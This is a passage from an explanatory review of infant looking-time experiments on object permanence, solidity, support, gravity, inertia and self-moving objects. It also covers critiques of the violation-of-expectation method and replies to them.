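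Perhaps newborns could also succeed with a display that suited their eyes. They cannot follow a moving object smoothly, because their gaze moves in jumps and lags behind. Valenza, Leo and Simion (2006), in *Perceptual Completion in Newborn Human Infants*, therefore used stroboscopic motion, in which an object appears in one position and then in another, so newborns can follow it with jumps of their gaze. Infants with an average age of 72 hours then treated the partly hidden object as one connected thing. With smooth motion they failed, as Slater's newborns had. Valenza and Bulf (2011), in *Early development of object unity*, found the effect in newborns again. It disappeared when they removed the occluder, so the infants were not just joining any two pieces that moved together.

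This is the best evidence from human infants that filling in the hidden part of an object does not require months of watching objects. The newborns did have three days of visual experience, though most of it was of faces and blankets at close range. They could also see part of the object the whole time. An infant could join two visible ends and still have no expectation about an object that is completely out of sight.

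Researchers still disagree about what improves between birth and four months. Johnson (2004) contrasts a core-principles account with a constructivist one. On the first, infants have the principles from the start and only have to get better at detecting the motion and depth that the principles apply to. On the second, infants begin with visible fragments and learn to assemble them. In an eye-tracking study of three-month-olds, Johnson, Jonathan Slemmer and Dima Amso found that the infants who later preferred the broken rod had looked at the moving rod more and followed it better. This result fits both accounts, because good scanning might teach infants that the pieces belong together, or it might supply the information that an existing ability needs.

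### Things that touch, break or pour

Touching objects pose a different problem, because the boundary between them is in view but may be unmarked. Spelke, Breinlinger and colleagues (1993), in *Gestalt relations and object perception*, studied how infants of three, five and nine months divide up such displays, comparing events in which the whole display moved together with events in which it came apart. Three-month-olds looked longer when a simple object came apart, as the cohesion principle predicts. Differences in colour and shape, which adults use to tell two touching objects from one, had little influence on the younger infants.

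A little experience can help infants tell where one object ends and another begins. Amy Needham and Baillargeon showed infants of four and a half months a yellow cylinder touching a blue box. The infants did not seem to have decided whether it was one object or two. But infants who had first seen the box alone for five seconds looked longer when the cylinder and box moved together, so they had expected two objects. Spelke thinks infants fill the gaps in their first rules through this kind of learning.

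In 2008, Erik Cheries and colleagues tested how infants of 10 and 12 months respond when an object visibly loses its cohesion. An experimenter put crackers one at a time into two containers, and the infant was free to crawl to either. Infants usually went to the container with more cracker. They no longer did so if the experimenter broke one of the crackers in half on the way, although the amount of food was the same and similar hand movements didn't disrupt other infants' choices. Because the experiment measured which food infants chose, the result doesn't depend on how one interprets looking.

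Gavin Huntley-Fenner, Susan Carey and Andrea Solimando compared piles of sand, which lacks cohesion, with solid objects made to look like piles of sand. Eight-month-olds watched each thing go behind a screen, and then the screen came down to show either the right number or too few. The infants looked longer when there were too few solid objects, but not when there were too few sand piles. They could see the sand, but they seem to have lacked a way to keep track of a pile as one thing.

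Research on such materials suggests that infants do have some expectations about them. *Physics for infants* (Hespos and vanMarle, 2012) reviews this research alongside the work on objects. Susan Hespos and colleagues habituated five-month-olds to a glass being tipped back and forth, which held either blue water or a solid that looked like the water when still. The infants then saw either water pour or the solid tumble out of another glass, and they looked longer when the material differed from the one they had watched before. So infants can tell from how a material moves whether it will hold its shape, which they would need to know before applying the solidity principle to it.

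### Completely hidden objects

The drawbridge experiment tested solidity and object permanence together. If infants are surprised when a screen swings through a hidden box, they must expect both that the box is still there and that it is solid. Baillargeon and colleagues tested 21 infants with an average age of five months and 12 days. They produced the impossible event with two identical stages and a one-way mirror. When the screen touched the box, one experimenter switched the lights so that the infant saw the second stage, where another experimenter lowered a matching screen over an empty floor. Adults who did not know the trick noticed only a flicker. The habituation event included the same flicker, so that infants would already have seen it before the test.

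Infants looked longer at the impossible event on all three pairs of test trials, whichever event came first. Among the 22 infants in the control experiment, those who saw the full swing first looked longer at it, but only on the first pair of trials. Infants may therefore find the full swing somewhat interesting in itself, but not enough to explain the main result. The statistical test gave a probability of about 4 in 10,000 that chance alone would produce a difference this large. That figure is probably too low, because the analysis pooled the variation across trials instead of comparing the effect with how much infants differed from one another.

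Piaget's explanation of Laurent's looking does not work here, because these infants were not continuing anything they had done to the box. They also had to remember the box for at least three seconds, the time the screen took to reach it after hiding it. They needed to represent only that something solid stood there and roughly how far back it was, so the experiment does not show that they pictured the box in any detail.

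Baillargeon replaced the mirrors with a platform that lowered the box out of the way while the screen hid it. She removed the box altogether in the control condition, because a box standing to one side might have distracted the infants from the screen. The table gives her average looking times in seconds. In the rows with a hidden object, the full swing is the impossible event.

| Age and group | Infants | Hidden object | Full swing | Shorter swing |
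|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4½ months | 12 | Box | 29.2 | 17.7 |
| 4½ months | 12 | None | 15.1 | 16.2 |
| 3½ months, fast habituators | 9 | Box | 23.8 | 14.7 |
| 3½ months, slow habituators | 11 | Box | 23.5 | 27.7 |
| 3½ months, fast habituators | 7 | None | 17.1 | 19.8 |
| 3½ months, slow habituators | 12 | None | 20.3 | 18.3 |
| 3½ months, fast habituators, repeat study | 12 | Mr. Potato Head | 22.0 | 14.2 |
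| 3½ months, slow habituators, repeat study | 12 | Mr. Potato Head | 23.2 | 26.4 |

As a group, the younger infants showed no effect. It appeared only in those who had habituated within six or seven trials, and Baillargeon separated them from the rest after looking at the data. Such a split can easily produce a pattern by chance. But she found the same pattern when she repeated the experiment with 24 new infants, a more attractive toy and the same dividing line, which makes chance a much less likely explanation. It is unclear why the slower infants didn't show the effect. They had watched the habituation event for longer and were fussier during the test, so they may just have been tired.

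Baillargeon thought that infants might learn object permanence from a few observations, such as seeing their own hands pass in front of and behind things, and did not conclude that it is innate. Other psychologists doubt that the looking times in the experiment reflect expectations about hidden objects. Bogartz, Shinskey and Schilling (2000), in *Object Permanence in Five-and-a-Half-Month-Old Infants?*, attribute them to preferences for novel and familiar displays.

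In 1991, Baillargeon and Julia DeVos tested three-and-a-half-month-olds without a swinging screen. A carrot slid along a track, passed behind a screen with a large window in its upper half, and came out the other side. A short carrot could pass below the window without showing. A tall carrot should have appeared in the window but did not. Infants looked longer at the tall carrot's trip, and Baillargeon and DeVos concluded that the infants had represented the carrot's existence, height and path while it was out of sight.

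An earlier version of the experiment suggests that infants did not look longer merely because a tall object and a window interested them. Baillargeon and Marcia Graber tested infants of five and a half months with toy rabbits, and first showed some of them two identical rabbits, one on each side of the screen. These infants looked about equally at the tall and short rabbits' trips. Two rabbits would explain the event, since one could stop behind the screen before the window and the other could come out at the far side. If infants had simply found the tall rabbit more interesting, seeing a second one should not have removed the preference.

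Andréa Aguiar and Baillargeon found that younger infants succeed only on simpler versions of the task. At two and a half months, infants looked longer when a toy mouse went behind one screen and came out from behind another without appearing in the gap between them. When a narrow strip joined the screens at the top, they did not look longer, though the mouse should still have been visible below the strip. By three months, they detected that violation too. Infants therefore seem to expect hidden objects to persist before they can judge well when an object should be hidden.

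### Where a hidden object can go

In 1992, Spelke and colleagues tested whether infants could work out where an unseen movement must end. Four-month-olds watched a ball drop behind a screen, which then rose to show the ball on the floor. Once the infants had habituated, the experimenters added a shelf above the floor, lowered the screen and dropped the ball again. When the screen rose, the ball was either on the shelf, where it should have landed, or on the floor beneath. Infants looked longer when the ball was on the floor, even though they had seen it there throughout habituation. Other infants, who saw the same final scenes without the fall, showed no such preference.

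In a second experiment, the upper surface had a gap wide enough for a small ball to fall through but too narrow for a large one. Four-month-olds looked longer when the large ball ended up below the surface. In an experiment with infants of two and a half months, the ball rolled along the stage behind a screen. After the infants had habituated, the experimenters put a barrier in the ball's path, with the top of the barrier showing above the screen. The infants looked longer when the ball ended up on the far side of the barrier.

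These experiments cannot separate continuity from solidity. A ball found beneath an unbroken shelf might have passed through the shelf, violating solidity, or stopped existing above it and started again below, violating continuity. Infants who expected only one of these principles to hold would still be surprised, provided they ruled out the explanation that violates the other.

In 1995 Spelke, Roberta Kestenbaum, Daniel Simons and Debra Wein tested continuity separately from solidity by using two screens with nothing blocking the path between them. They showed four-month-olds an object that went behind one screen and, after a pause, an identical object that came out from behind the other. One group also saw an object cross the gap between the screens, while the other group saw nothing cross it. The experimenters then removed the screens and presented either one object or two. Infants who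 had seen nothing cross the gap looked longer at one object, which suggests that they had expected two. Infants who had seen an object cross it showed the opposite tendency.

The same researchers varied how long the object stayed behind a single wide screen. When the object comes out much too soon for its speed, adults assume that a second object was already behind the screen. Four-month-olds gave no clear sign of assuming this, so they seem to care whether a path is connected but not whether the timing makes sense.

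Looking times measure an infant's response after an event. In 2003 Scott Johnson, Amso and Slemmer measured what infants predict during one. They used an eye tracker, a camera that measures gaze direction from light reflected off the eye, while infants watched a ball move back and forth behind a box. An infant who expects the ball to keep moving should sometimes look to the far side before it comes out. Six-month-olds did this more often than four-month-olds. The four-month-olds looked ahead no more often than infants who saw a ball reappear at unpredictable places, so their few correct glances may have been luck.

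The experimenters then gave another group of four-month-olds two minutes of training in which the ball moved along the same path with no box. When the ball later passed behind the box, these infants looked ahead about as often as six-month-olds. The training did not make six-month-olds look ahead more often. Johnson and colleagues took the four-month-olds' improvement as evidence that infants learn to represent hidden objects from experience, and that at four months they are ready to learn this quickly.

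The training may have strengthened a weak expectation rather than created a new one. The infants never saw anything go out of sight during those two minutes, so they cannot have learned from them that hidden balls come back. They learned where this ball goes, and to use that knowledge with the box in place, they had to treat the ball as still following its path when they could not see it. Johnson and Sarah Shuwairi found in 2009 that the gain was gone after half an hour but came back after a single reminder trial, which looks more like remembering a particular path than learning a principle.

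The infants who failed to look ahead were four months old, the same age as those who looked longer at the ball under the shelf. The two results are compatible because anticipating requires an infant to work out the answer in a second or so and move her eyes in time, while in Spelke's experiments she can look at the outcome for as long as she likes. The gap between looking and reaching is similar, and Munakata's account of weaker and stronger memories could explain both gaps.

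### Differences that infants overlook

Adults who see a duck go behind a screen and a shoe come out conclude that there are two objects. Fei Xu and Susan Carey found in 1996 that ten-month-olds do not. In the experiment, two toys took turns coming out from behind a screen several times, and then the screen came down to show either both or only one. Infants already tend to look longer at two toys than at one. If ten-month-olds had inferred that there were two, the missing toy should have reduced or reversed that preference, but it did not. Twelve-month-olds did look longer at the single toy.

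The ten-month-olds succeeded if they first saw both toys at once, one on each side of the screen. They could therefore remember two hidden objects and respond when one was missing. They inferred that there were two objects from seeing two places occupied at the same time, but not from seeing two very different appearances. Xu reported in 2002 that nine-month-olds succeeded if an adult gave each toy its own name as it appeared, but not if the adult used the same name for both.

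Teresa Wilcox and Baillargeon thought that the task underestimated what younger infants know, because an infant has to sum up everything she saw before the screen came down and compare it with a new scene. They devised a test in which the impossible event happens while the infant is watching. A ball goes behind a screen and a box comes out at the other side. If the screen is wide, both could be behind it together. If it is too narrow to hide both at once, the event should look wrong only to an infant who takes the ball and the box for different objects. Wilcox and Baillargeon (1998), in *Object individuation in young infants*, found that infants of seven and a half months looked longer with the narrow screen, but not when a ball went in and a ball came out. Infants of four and a half months also passed the test.

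The ball in these experiments was green with coloured dots and the box was red with silver thumbtacks, so they differed in several ways at once. *Object individuation* (Wilcox, 1999) varied one feature at a time. Infants used differences in shape and size from four and a half months, pattern only from seven and a half months, and colour only from eleven and a half months, although they can see colours long before that. It makes some sense for infants to rely on colour last, because shape and size affect where an object can fit and what will hide it, while a ball's colour doesn't affect how it moves.

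Young infants use an object's height in some kinds of event but not in others. The three-month lag that Baillargeon explains by event categories comes from an experiment in which she and Hespos lowered a tall object with a knob on top behind a short occluder or into a short container until only the knob showed. Both were too short to hide that much of the object. The experimenters used containers with the back and bottom cut away as the occluders, so that the events looked alike. Infants of five and a half and six and a half months still failed to notice the violation with the real container.

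Infants of two and a half months already expect an object inside a container to move with it. In another experiment, published in 2001, Hespos and Baillargeon lowered an object into a container and then slid the container forward and to one side, which revealed the object standing where the container had been. The infants looked longer at this than at a matched event that was physically possible. Infants do not expect a tall object to stick out of the top of a container until five months later. When the experimenter instead lowers a cover over the object, they do not take the object's height into account until they are about a year old.

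## Looking-time experiments on collisions, support, gravity and inertia

To predict whether a door will slam or a cup will fall, an infant needs to know what is pushing the object or holding it up. By two and a half months, infants look longer when a ball turns up on the wrong side of a barrier. Their expectations about falling, stopping and turning take most of the first year or longer to appear, and one can appear months before another that seems closely related.

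### Launching

The Belgian psychologist Albert Michotte showed adults a black square that slid up to a red one. When the black square stopped, the red one moved off at the same speed. According to *Michotte’s research on perceptual impressions of causality*, a recent replication study, people see the black square knock the red one away, although they know they are looking at shapes on a screen.

Michotte proposed in 1946 that people see such a push directly and that the ability appears very early. He had no data from children, as Saxe and Carey note in *The perception of Causality in Infancy* (2006). Alan Leslie supplied some in *The Perception of Causality in Infants* (1982), which found that infants of four and a half and eight months notice certain breaks in a launching event. But an infant could notice a break without realizing that one object made the other move.

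In 1987 Leslie and Stephanie Keeble habituated six-month-olds to a film of one brick launching another, then ran the film backwards. This reversed the direction and order of the bricks' movements, and the brick that had done the pushing now got pushed. Other infants saw a film in which the second brick moved only after a half-second delay. Running that film backwards also reversed the direction and order, but neither brick pushed the other. The infants' looking recovered more when the launching film was reversed than when the delayed film was, which suggests that they had registered which brick did the pushing.

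Another possible explanation is that infants see the launch as one continuous movement and the delayed version as two separate ones, and find it easier to notice when a single movement is reversed. Even newborns look more at launches than at displays that interrupt the movement, according to *A comparative study of causal perception in Guinea baboons*. A preference for unbroken movement would be enough to explain this.

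### Hidden collisions and the size of the striker

William Ball reported a different kind of test at a conference in 1973. Infants watched one block go behind a screen, and then a second block, partly hidden at the far edge, began to move. Once they had habituated, Ball took the screen away. The first block then either hit the second or stopped short of it, and in both cases the second moved off. Infants looked longer when the blocks did not touch. Infants who had not first seen the event with the screen did not, so the others had apparently assumed an unseen collision.

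Molina, Van de Walle and colleagues (2004) take Ball's and Leslie's results to show that six-month-olds connect the movements of two inanimate objects only if the objects touch. Simpler versions of the contact principle may appear earlier. Kominsky, Li and Carey (2022), in *Infants' Attributions of Insides and Animacy in Causal Interactions*, cite an experiment in which three-month-olds showed surprise when a person reached towards an object and it changed without being touched.

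Infants also seem to know that the principle does not apply to people. Amanda Woodward, Ann Phillips and Spelke repeated Ball's experiment in 1993 with seven-month-olds and much larger objects, as Baillargeon, Wu and colleagues (2009) describe in a chapter of *The Origins of Object Knowledge*. Some infants saw two wheeled pillars about the size of a person, and others saw a man and a woman walking along the same path. When the screen was gone, infants looked longer if the second pillar set off without a collision, but with people they looked about equally whether or not there was a collision. Saxe, Tzelnic and Carey (2007), in *Knowing who dunnit*, list many other studies in which infants expected an inert object to move if, and only if, something hit it.

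Laura Kotovsky and Baillargeon asked whether infants also expect a harder hit to have a larger effect. They rolled a cylinder down a ramp into a toy bug on wheels. At two and a half months, infants already expected the bug to roll when the cylinder hit it and to stay still otherwise. In later experiments, infants first saw a medium-sized cylinder send the bug halfway along its track, then saw a larger cylinder and a smaller one each send it to the end. Infants of 11 months, and later of six and a half months, looked longer when the small cylinder did this. At five and a half months the evidence was weaker.

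Neither infants nor adults could know in advance how far the bug should roll, so the infants had to judge by how far the medium cylinder had sent it. Other infants, who had first seen the medium cylinder send the bug to the end of the track, looked about equally at the two test events, so the small cylinder was not just more interesting to watch.

### What keeps a box from falling

An object stays up only if it has enough contact, of the right kind, with something else. Christopher Bird and Nathan Emery set out these conditions in *Rooks perceive support relations similar to six-month-old babies* (2009). Baillargeon, Needham, DeVos and others found that human infants start to take these conditions into account one at a time. In most of the experiments, a gloved hand pushed a box along a platform or let go of it beside the platform.

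At about three months, infants look longer if a hand pushes a box completely off a platform and the box stays in the air. They seem to accept any contact with the platform as enough support. Between about four and a half and five and a half months, they begin to look longer when the hand releases the box against the side of the platform and the box stays there.

Infants of five and a half months still accept a box that stays up with only a corner on the platform. At six and a half months, they look longer if the box stays up after a hand has pushed it until only 15% of its underside rests on the platform, but not if 70% still does.

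Infants learn to consider the box's shape last, at about twelve and a half months. An L-shaped box with half its underside on a platform stays there if the heavy end is over the platform, but tips if the heavy end sticks out. Younger infants treat the two cases alike.

Baillargeon has suggested that infants learn each condition when they begin to have the relevant experience. At about six months, for example, they start to sit up and put things down on tables and trays, and some of those things fall off. The timing fits, but many other abilities develop at the same age.

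Infants' mistakes provide better evidence that they are following simple rules. An infant who judges only by how much of a box's underside is supported should look longer at some stable boxes. A lopsided box can stay up with less than half its underside on the platform if its heavy end is there. Su-hua Wang, Yu Zhang and Baillargeon reported in 2016 that infants do look longer at such boxes. Baillargeon had already noted in 2002 that very young infants sometimes respond to commonplace events as if they were odd. An incomplete rule would explain this mistake, which an infant who looked longer only at things that never happen would not make.

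### Falling and rolling downhill

Spelke and colleagues tested infants' expectations about gravity in 1992. Infants watched a ball drop behind a screen, which then rose to show the ball resting on a platform. After the infants had habituated, the experimenters removed the platform and dropped the ball again. The screen rose to show the ball either in a new position on the floor or hanging in the air at its old height. Six-month-olds looked longer at the hanging ball. Four-month-olds looked longer at the ball on the floor, so they responded to its new position rather than to the missing support.

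Kim and Spelke report that the same change between four and six months appeared when infants could see the ball stop in mid-air, and four-month-olds had passed the shelf test, in which the ball was hidden. The younger infants' difficulty was therefore not with hidden objects. They knew that a falling ball would not go through a surface, but perhaps not that it would keep falling until it reached one.

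This seems to contradict the finding that three-month-olds expect a box to fall if it has nothing under it, but the events differ. A three-month-old may have learned that things fall when they leave a platform or a hand, but not where they must stop falling.

For their experiments, Kim and Spelke filmed one ball speeding up as it rolled down a 30-degree slope and another slowing down as it rolled up. To make the unnatural events, they tilted the camera and the striped background so that the ball rolling downhill appeared to speed up as it climbed. Adults found the unnatural films very strange.

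Sixteen seven-month-olds first habituated to a film of natural motion. Half of them watched a ball speed up as it rolled down, and then saw two films of a ball rolling up. In one, the ball slowed down, which is natural but differs from what they had been watching. In the other, it sped up, which was familiar but is physically wrong for a ball rolling up. Overall, the seven-month-olds looked longer at the unnatural films, while sixteen five-month-olds looked longer at the natural ones. The younger infants had evidently noticed whether the ball was speeding up or slowing down, but they did not connect this with which way was down.

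In a simpler experiment, Kim and Spelke habituated eight five-month-olds and eight seven-month-olds to a ball rolling along a level surface at a constant speed, then showed them a ball that started from rest and rolled either down or up. The seven-month-olds looked longer when it rolled up, and the five-month-olds looked about equally at both. Showing the events on television does not explain the younger infants' result. After watching a real ball roll down a slope, another eight five-month-olds looked longer at the film of a ball going up, so they could tell the directions apart on the screen and relate them to the real event.

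It is unclear whether the seven-month-olds found the unnatural films impossible or merely unusual. Kim and Spelke doubt that frequency alone explains the result, because infants had presumably seen more things roll down than up, yet showed no general preference for upward motion.

Children seem to learn about gravity in one situation after another. If they acquired a single idea of it at about six months, that idea should help them with other events too. Kim and Spelke (1999) tested this with a ball that rolled off the edge of a flat surface and then continued in a straight line through the air, dropped vertically, or followed the natural curve. In tests where children watched the whole movement, sensitivity to inertia developed between seven months and two years, while sensitivity to gravity began to develop only after three years. Video models also have trouble with gravity and collisions,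 though perhaps for other reasons.

### Moving in a straight line

Spelke and colleagues got even weaker results for inertia. In the 1994 experiments, a ball rolled diagonally across a billiard-style table and disappeared under a screen. The screen then rose to show the ball at rest in the opposite corner. During the test, the ball started from a different corner. It ended either in a new corner straight ahead or in the familiar corner, which it could have reached only by turning at a right angle under the screen.

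At four and a half months, infants spent about 42% of their looking time on the outcome in which the ball had turned, and at 12 months about 47%. No age group looked longer at this outcome, although adults rated the event as highly unnatural.

Spelke and colleagues ran two checks. They first put a barrier in front of the corner where the ball usually ended up. Infants of six and ten months looked longer when the ball appeared behind the barrier, at 57% and 59% of their looking time, so the table and method could detect an expectation about solidity. The researchers then made both final positions new to the infants, because an interest in novelty might have masked a weak expectation. Eight-month-olds reliably preferred the turn, spending 58% of their looking time on it. Ten-month-olds spent 54%, which was not a reliable preference, and infants of four and six months showed no preference.

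Puzzlingly, much younger infants act as if they expect smooth motion. Two-month-olds follow a moving object with their eyes along a straight line or a gentle curve, and infants who have just begun to reach, at about four months, aim for where a moving object will be. Spelke and colleagues concluded that infants' actions and their reasoning rely on separate mechanisms, and that the knowledge in one is mostly unavailable to the other.

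Baillargeon, Wu and colleagues offer the simpler explanation that infants may not have noticed how far the ball had strayed from its path. A large insert filled most of the left side of Spelke's table, and the ball came to rest in one corner or the other of a notch in the insert, so the two positions were closer together than the description suggests. The barrier test does not rule this out, because infants only had to see which side of the barrier the ball was on. To detect a turn, they had to compare the ball's position with the direction in which it had been rolling.

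Yuyan Luo, Lisa Kaufman and Baillargeon therefore gave five-month-olds a violation that was hard to miss. A hand hit a small felt-covered box, which slid across the stage in full view. In one event, the box reached a wall and came back. In the other, the wall was further away, and the box turned back at the same point without touching anything. The infants looked longer at the second event.

This is three months earlier than the first sign of inertia in Spelke's experiments, but it may not be evidence of inertia. A box that reverses has to stop and start again in the other direction, and infants who knew only that inert objects need a push to start moving would find that strange. Infants saw no such start when the object made a right-angled turn under the screen.

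### Objects that can move themselves

Luo, Kaufman and Baillargeon showed another group of five-month-olds the same two events, except that the hand lay still on the stage and the box started moving by itself. These infants looked only briefly at the two reversals, and for about the same time at each. Pillars and people differ in many ways besides the ability to move, but here both groups saw the same box travel the same path with the same motor noise, so seeing it start by itself was enough to change which movements infants would accept from it.

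The next experiment tested whether a box that moves by itself confuses infants so that they have no expectations about it. The box travelled across the stage and back, passing either under a table or, apparently, straight through a solid block. Infants who had seen it start by itself looked longer when it went through the block than when it went under the table. Infants who had seen a hand push it looked for a long time at both events, which makes sense because the box turned round for no apparent reason in both.

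The researchers also raised a screen in front of the box, then lowered the screen to reveal an empty stage. Six-month-olds looked at this for a long time whether or not they had seen the box move by itself. But if a second screen stood next to the first, infants who had seen the box move by itself looked less. They seem to have concluded that it had slipped behind the other screen. In a related experiment with four-month-olds, a column and a ball appeared to swap places behind a screen. This surprised the infants only if they had no evidence that the objects could move themselves.

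In further experiments, infants of five to six and a half months also did not look longer when the self-moving box hung in the air without support or stayed still when something hit it. So infants do not apply what they know about contact, support and reversals to an object that moves itself, but they still expect it to obey continuity and solidity.

Baillargeon, Wu and colleagues think that infants assume such an object has an internal source of energy. Infants could instead be using a less abstract rule, for instance that things which start moving by themselves may do so again. That rule would explain the reversal and the move to the second screen, but it is harder to see how it would explain a box that hangs motionless in the air.

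The distinction helps explain why expectations about forces come late. Whether an object needs a push to move or support to stay up depends on what kind of object it is, so infants have to sort objects into kinds before they can rely on these regularities.

### Teaching infants a rule early

If infants learn rules about support and height from particular kinds of experience, experimenters should be able to teach them these rules early by providing that experience. A few well-chosen examples should be enough to teach a rule if Baillargeon's account of explanation-based learning is right.

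In one series of experiments, researchers tried to teach 11- and 12-month-olds that an object's shape affects its stability. Infants this age normally judge stability by whether half the object's underside is supported. The infants watched an experimenter place lopsided objects on a base, then saw still displays of a new object on a new base, so they could not rely on remembering the examples. Twelve-month-olds learned the rule from as few as two examples, and 11-month-olds from three. The infants did not learn it when the researchers changed the events to make them hard to explain.

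Wang and Baillargeon's experiments on covers followed the same plan and taught infants the height rule at nine months instead of the usual 12. Infants saw covers lowered over a tall object. Tall covers hid it completely, and short ones left its lower part showing. In one of the versions that did not teach the rule, the experimenters first showed infants that all the covers were equally shallow inside. The tall covers still hid more of the object, but infants no longer had a good explanation for this correlation.

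In 2005 Wang and Baillargeon got eight-month-olds to notice height in a covering event with a single trial and no teaching. The infants saw a short cover standing in front of a tall object before it went over the object and hid it completely. They looked longer at this impossible result. Infants already attend to height when one thing stands in front of another, and these infants apparently remembered the heights when the cover went over the object.

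This makes it less clear what infants learned in the longer teaching experiments. They may have learned a new rule, or the contrasting examples may have drawn their attention to a feature whose importance they could already work out. Either way, what the examples had in common mattered more than how much the infants watched. An infant who learns from two or three examples is also drawing on a year of looking at and handling things, so comparing those examples with the millions of clips a video model needs would be misleading.

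The ages below are the youngest at which the experiments found reasonably clear evidence. These ages depend on the display, and a simpler display might lower some of them.

| Expectation | Earliest clear evidence | Younger infants |
|---|---|---|
| An inert object rolls when something hits it | 2½ months | |
| A box with no contact at all falls | 3 months | |
| Contact with the side of a platform is not enough | 4½ to 5½ months | Accept any contact |
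| An inert box does not turn back by itself | 5 months | |
| A falling ball does not stop in mid-air | 6 months | No evidence at 4 months |
| One object in a launch does the pushing | 6 months | Notice certain breaks at 4½ months |
| A smaller striker has a smaller effect | 6½ months | Weaker evidence at 5½ months |
| A box needs enough of its underside supported | 6½ months | Accept a corner at 5½ months |
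| A ball speeds up downhill and slows down uphill | 7 months | No evidence at 5 months |
| A hidden ball keeps to a straight line | 8 months, weakly | No evidence at 4½ or 6 months |
| A lopsided box needs its heavy end supported | 12½ months, or 11 with teaching | Judge by the underside |
| A ball that rolls off an edge curves downwards | After 3 years | Sensitive to inertia by 2 years, but not to gravity |

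## Does longer looking show an expectation? Objections, replies and other measures

Nearly every age given so far for an infant's expectation is based on how long infants looked at something. Longer looking at an impossible event shows an expectation only if nothing about the event except the violation would hold their attention longer.

Critics mostly accept that infants look longer at events that violate a physical principle, but deny that the violation is the only possible explanation. Infants can respond differently to two events only if the events look different, and they look longer at many things that violate no principle. They may prefer an event because it is new to them, because it is familiar, or because more of it moves.

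### The objection applied to the rotating screen

Longer looking can reflect a preference for novelty in one experiment and for familiarity in another, because which preference infants show depends on how much they have already seen. In 1982, Susan Rose and colleagues let infants look at an object for a set time and then paired it with a new one. Infants of three and a half months preferred the familiar object after 10 seconds and the new one after 30. At six and a half months, they preferred the familiar object after 5 seconds and the new one after 15. Infants seem to prefer a familiar object until they have taken it in.

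In the drawbridge experiment, the impossible test event repeated the full swing from habituation, while the possible event showed a new, shorter movement. Infants who had not finished taking in the full swing might have looked longer at it because of that. Bogartz, Shinskey and Schilling (2000) reworked the experiment with 36 infants aged five and a half months and concluded that this kind of preference for the familiar swing drove the looking. Cara Cashon and Leslie Cohen raised a similar objection the same year. In 1999, Susan Rivera, Ann Wakeley and Jonas Langer had argued that infants may just prefer the full swing because it has more movement.

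The explanations make different predictions once the box is out of the way:

| Explanation | Box in the screen's path | Box to one side, or no box |
|---|---|---|
| Infants expect the box to stop the screen | Longer at the full swing | No difference |
| Infants prefer a new movement | Longer at the shorter swing | Longer at the shorter swing |
| Infants prefer a familiar movement | Longer at the full swing | Longer at the full swing |
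| Infants prefer more movement | Longer at the full swing | Longer at the full swing |

In Baillargeon's 1987 experiment, infants of four and a half months looked longer at the full swing only when there was a box behind the screen. Longer looking with the box in place fits three of the four explanations, so the control condition without the box is needed to separate them. A fixed preference for familiar movement, or for more movement, should have had about the same effect with and without the box.

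A critic could answer that the box makes the scene harder to take in, so infants go back to preferring what they know. But Baillargeon and colleagues' 1985 control condition also included a box, and infants in that condition showed no lasting preference for the full swing. The results at three and a half months also fit badly with a familiarity preference. As Margoni and colleagues point out, infants who had taken in the least should have preferred the familiar movement most. But only the fast habituators looked longer at the full swing.

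Sylvain Sirois and Iain Jackson made the objection more carefully in 2012. They habituated ten-month-old infants to either the full swing or the shorter one, so that neither movement was always the familiar one. According to Pätzold and Liszkowski (2020), in *Pupillometric VoE paradigm reveals that 18- but not 10-month-olds spontaneously represent occluded…*, Sirois and Jackson found the original effect again. But infants also looked longer at the full swing whichever movement they had habituated to, and longer at any event with a box in it, whether or not the event was possible. The impossible event has both a full swing and a box, so these two preferences together would make infants look longest at it even if none of them expected the box to stop the screen.

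These infants were about twice as old as those in the original studies. The 1987 control condition suggests that younger infants don't share this preference for the full swing, but it had only 12 infants. The drawbridge experiment is the best-known evidence for early object permanence, but probably not the strongest, because its two test events look so different.

### Replies from other experiments

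An experimenter can avoid creating familiarity by leaving out habituation. In 1993, Amy Needham and Baillargeon showed infants of four and a half months only test events. A gloved hand let go of a box either on a platform or in mid-air beside it, and the box stayed where it was. Infants looked longer at the box in mid-air. Other infants saw the box in the same two places with the hand still holding it, and they looked about equally at both, so the box's position alone does not explain why the first group looked longer. In 2004, Su-hua Wang, Baillargeon and Laura Brueckner also used only test trials in experiments on hidden objects. A floating box may still be unfamiliar to infants because of what they have seen in their months of life before the experiment. But if they find it strange because boxes have always fallen, that is close to what the experimenters wanted to show.

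Leaving out habituation does not rule out a preference for movement or some other feature of the display, so these experiments still need controls like the hand that keeps hold of the box. Experimenters can also show the same two events in both orders. In a 2005 study by Nora Newcombe and colleagues, five-month-olds watched someone bury an object and find it again in the same place. They then looked longer when the object turned up somewhere else. Infants who saw these events in the opposite order did not look longer at the second one. The change was equally new in both orders, so an interest in novelty should have made infants look longer at the second event both times.

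Some of the critics' explanations are hard to believe when worked out in detail. In the study with the toy rabbits, infants looked longer when a tall rabbit failed to appear in a high window. In 1997, Richard Bogartz, Jeanne Shinskey and Cindy Speaker suggested that infants watch only the rabbit's face and the thin strip of screen level with it. Only the tall rabbit's strip contained part of the new window, so only its trip would have looked new. Margoni and colleagues reply that the window was about seven times as large as the rabbit's face. Infants would have had to miss it on every trial with the short rabbit, even when the rabbit was behind the screen and there was nothing else to look at, and even after seeing the window on the tall-rabbit trials in between.

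In 1998, Marshall Haith objected more generally that crediting infants with knowledge was an extravagant way to explain how long they look, since ruling out one simple explanation still leaves many others. He also suspected that infants who see something odd feel only a vague unease, without knowing what is wrong. Unease doesn't easily explain why infants respond to the same odd event in one context and not in another. For instance, they accept the tall rabbit's trip after seeing two rabbits, and a vanishing box after seeing it move by itself.

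The defenders seem to have the better case on simplicity, because each low-level explanation covers one or two experiments, whereas a few principles about objects cover dozens. But the defenders also make exceptions, and Margoni and colleagues can point to many possible reasons when infants do not look longer at a violation. In one study, four-and-a-half-month-old girls noticed an object rolling through a hidden obstacle and boys did not, which Margoni and colleagues attribute to the slower development of boys' depth perception. In unpublished pilot work, Baillargeon found that infants looked longer at the possible event when a catchy melody was playing. Some of these explanations have independent support. For example, with a different layout, boys and girls of two and a half months both detected the obstacle violation. Still, if the defenders can explain every failure, it is hard to say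 what result would count against the method.

Paulus (2022) concluded that researchers should give up violation of expectation, while Stahl and Kibbe (2022) defended it as an important tool. Another reason for doubt comes from Celeste Kidd and colleagues, who reported in 2012 that seven-month-olds look away sooner from very predictable and very surprising events than from those in between. If that were true of looking in general, more surprise would not always mean longer looking. Margoni and colleagues reply that these infants could see an object appear or fail to appear more than a thousand times in a session, so the study tested pattern detection and is hardly comparable to showing infants one or two impossible events.

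### What 76 studies show together

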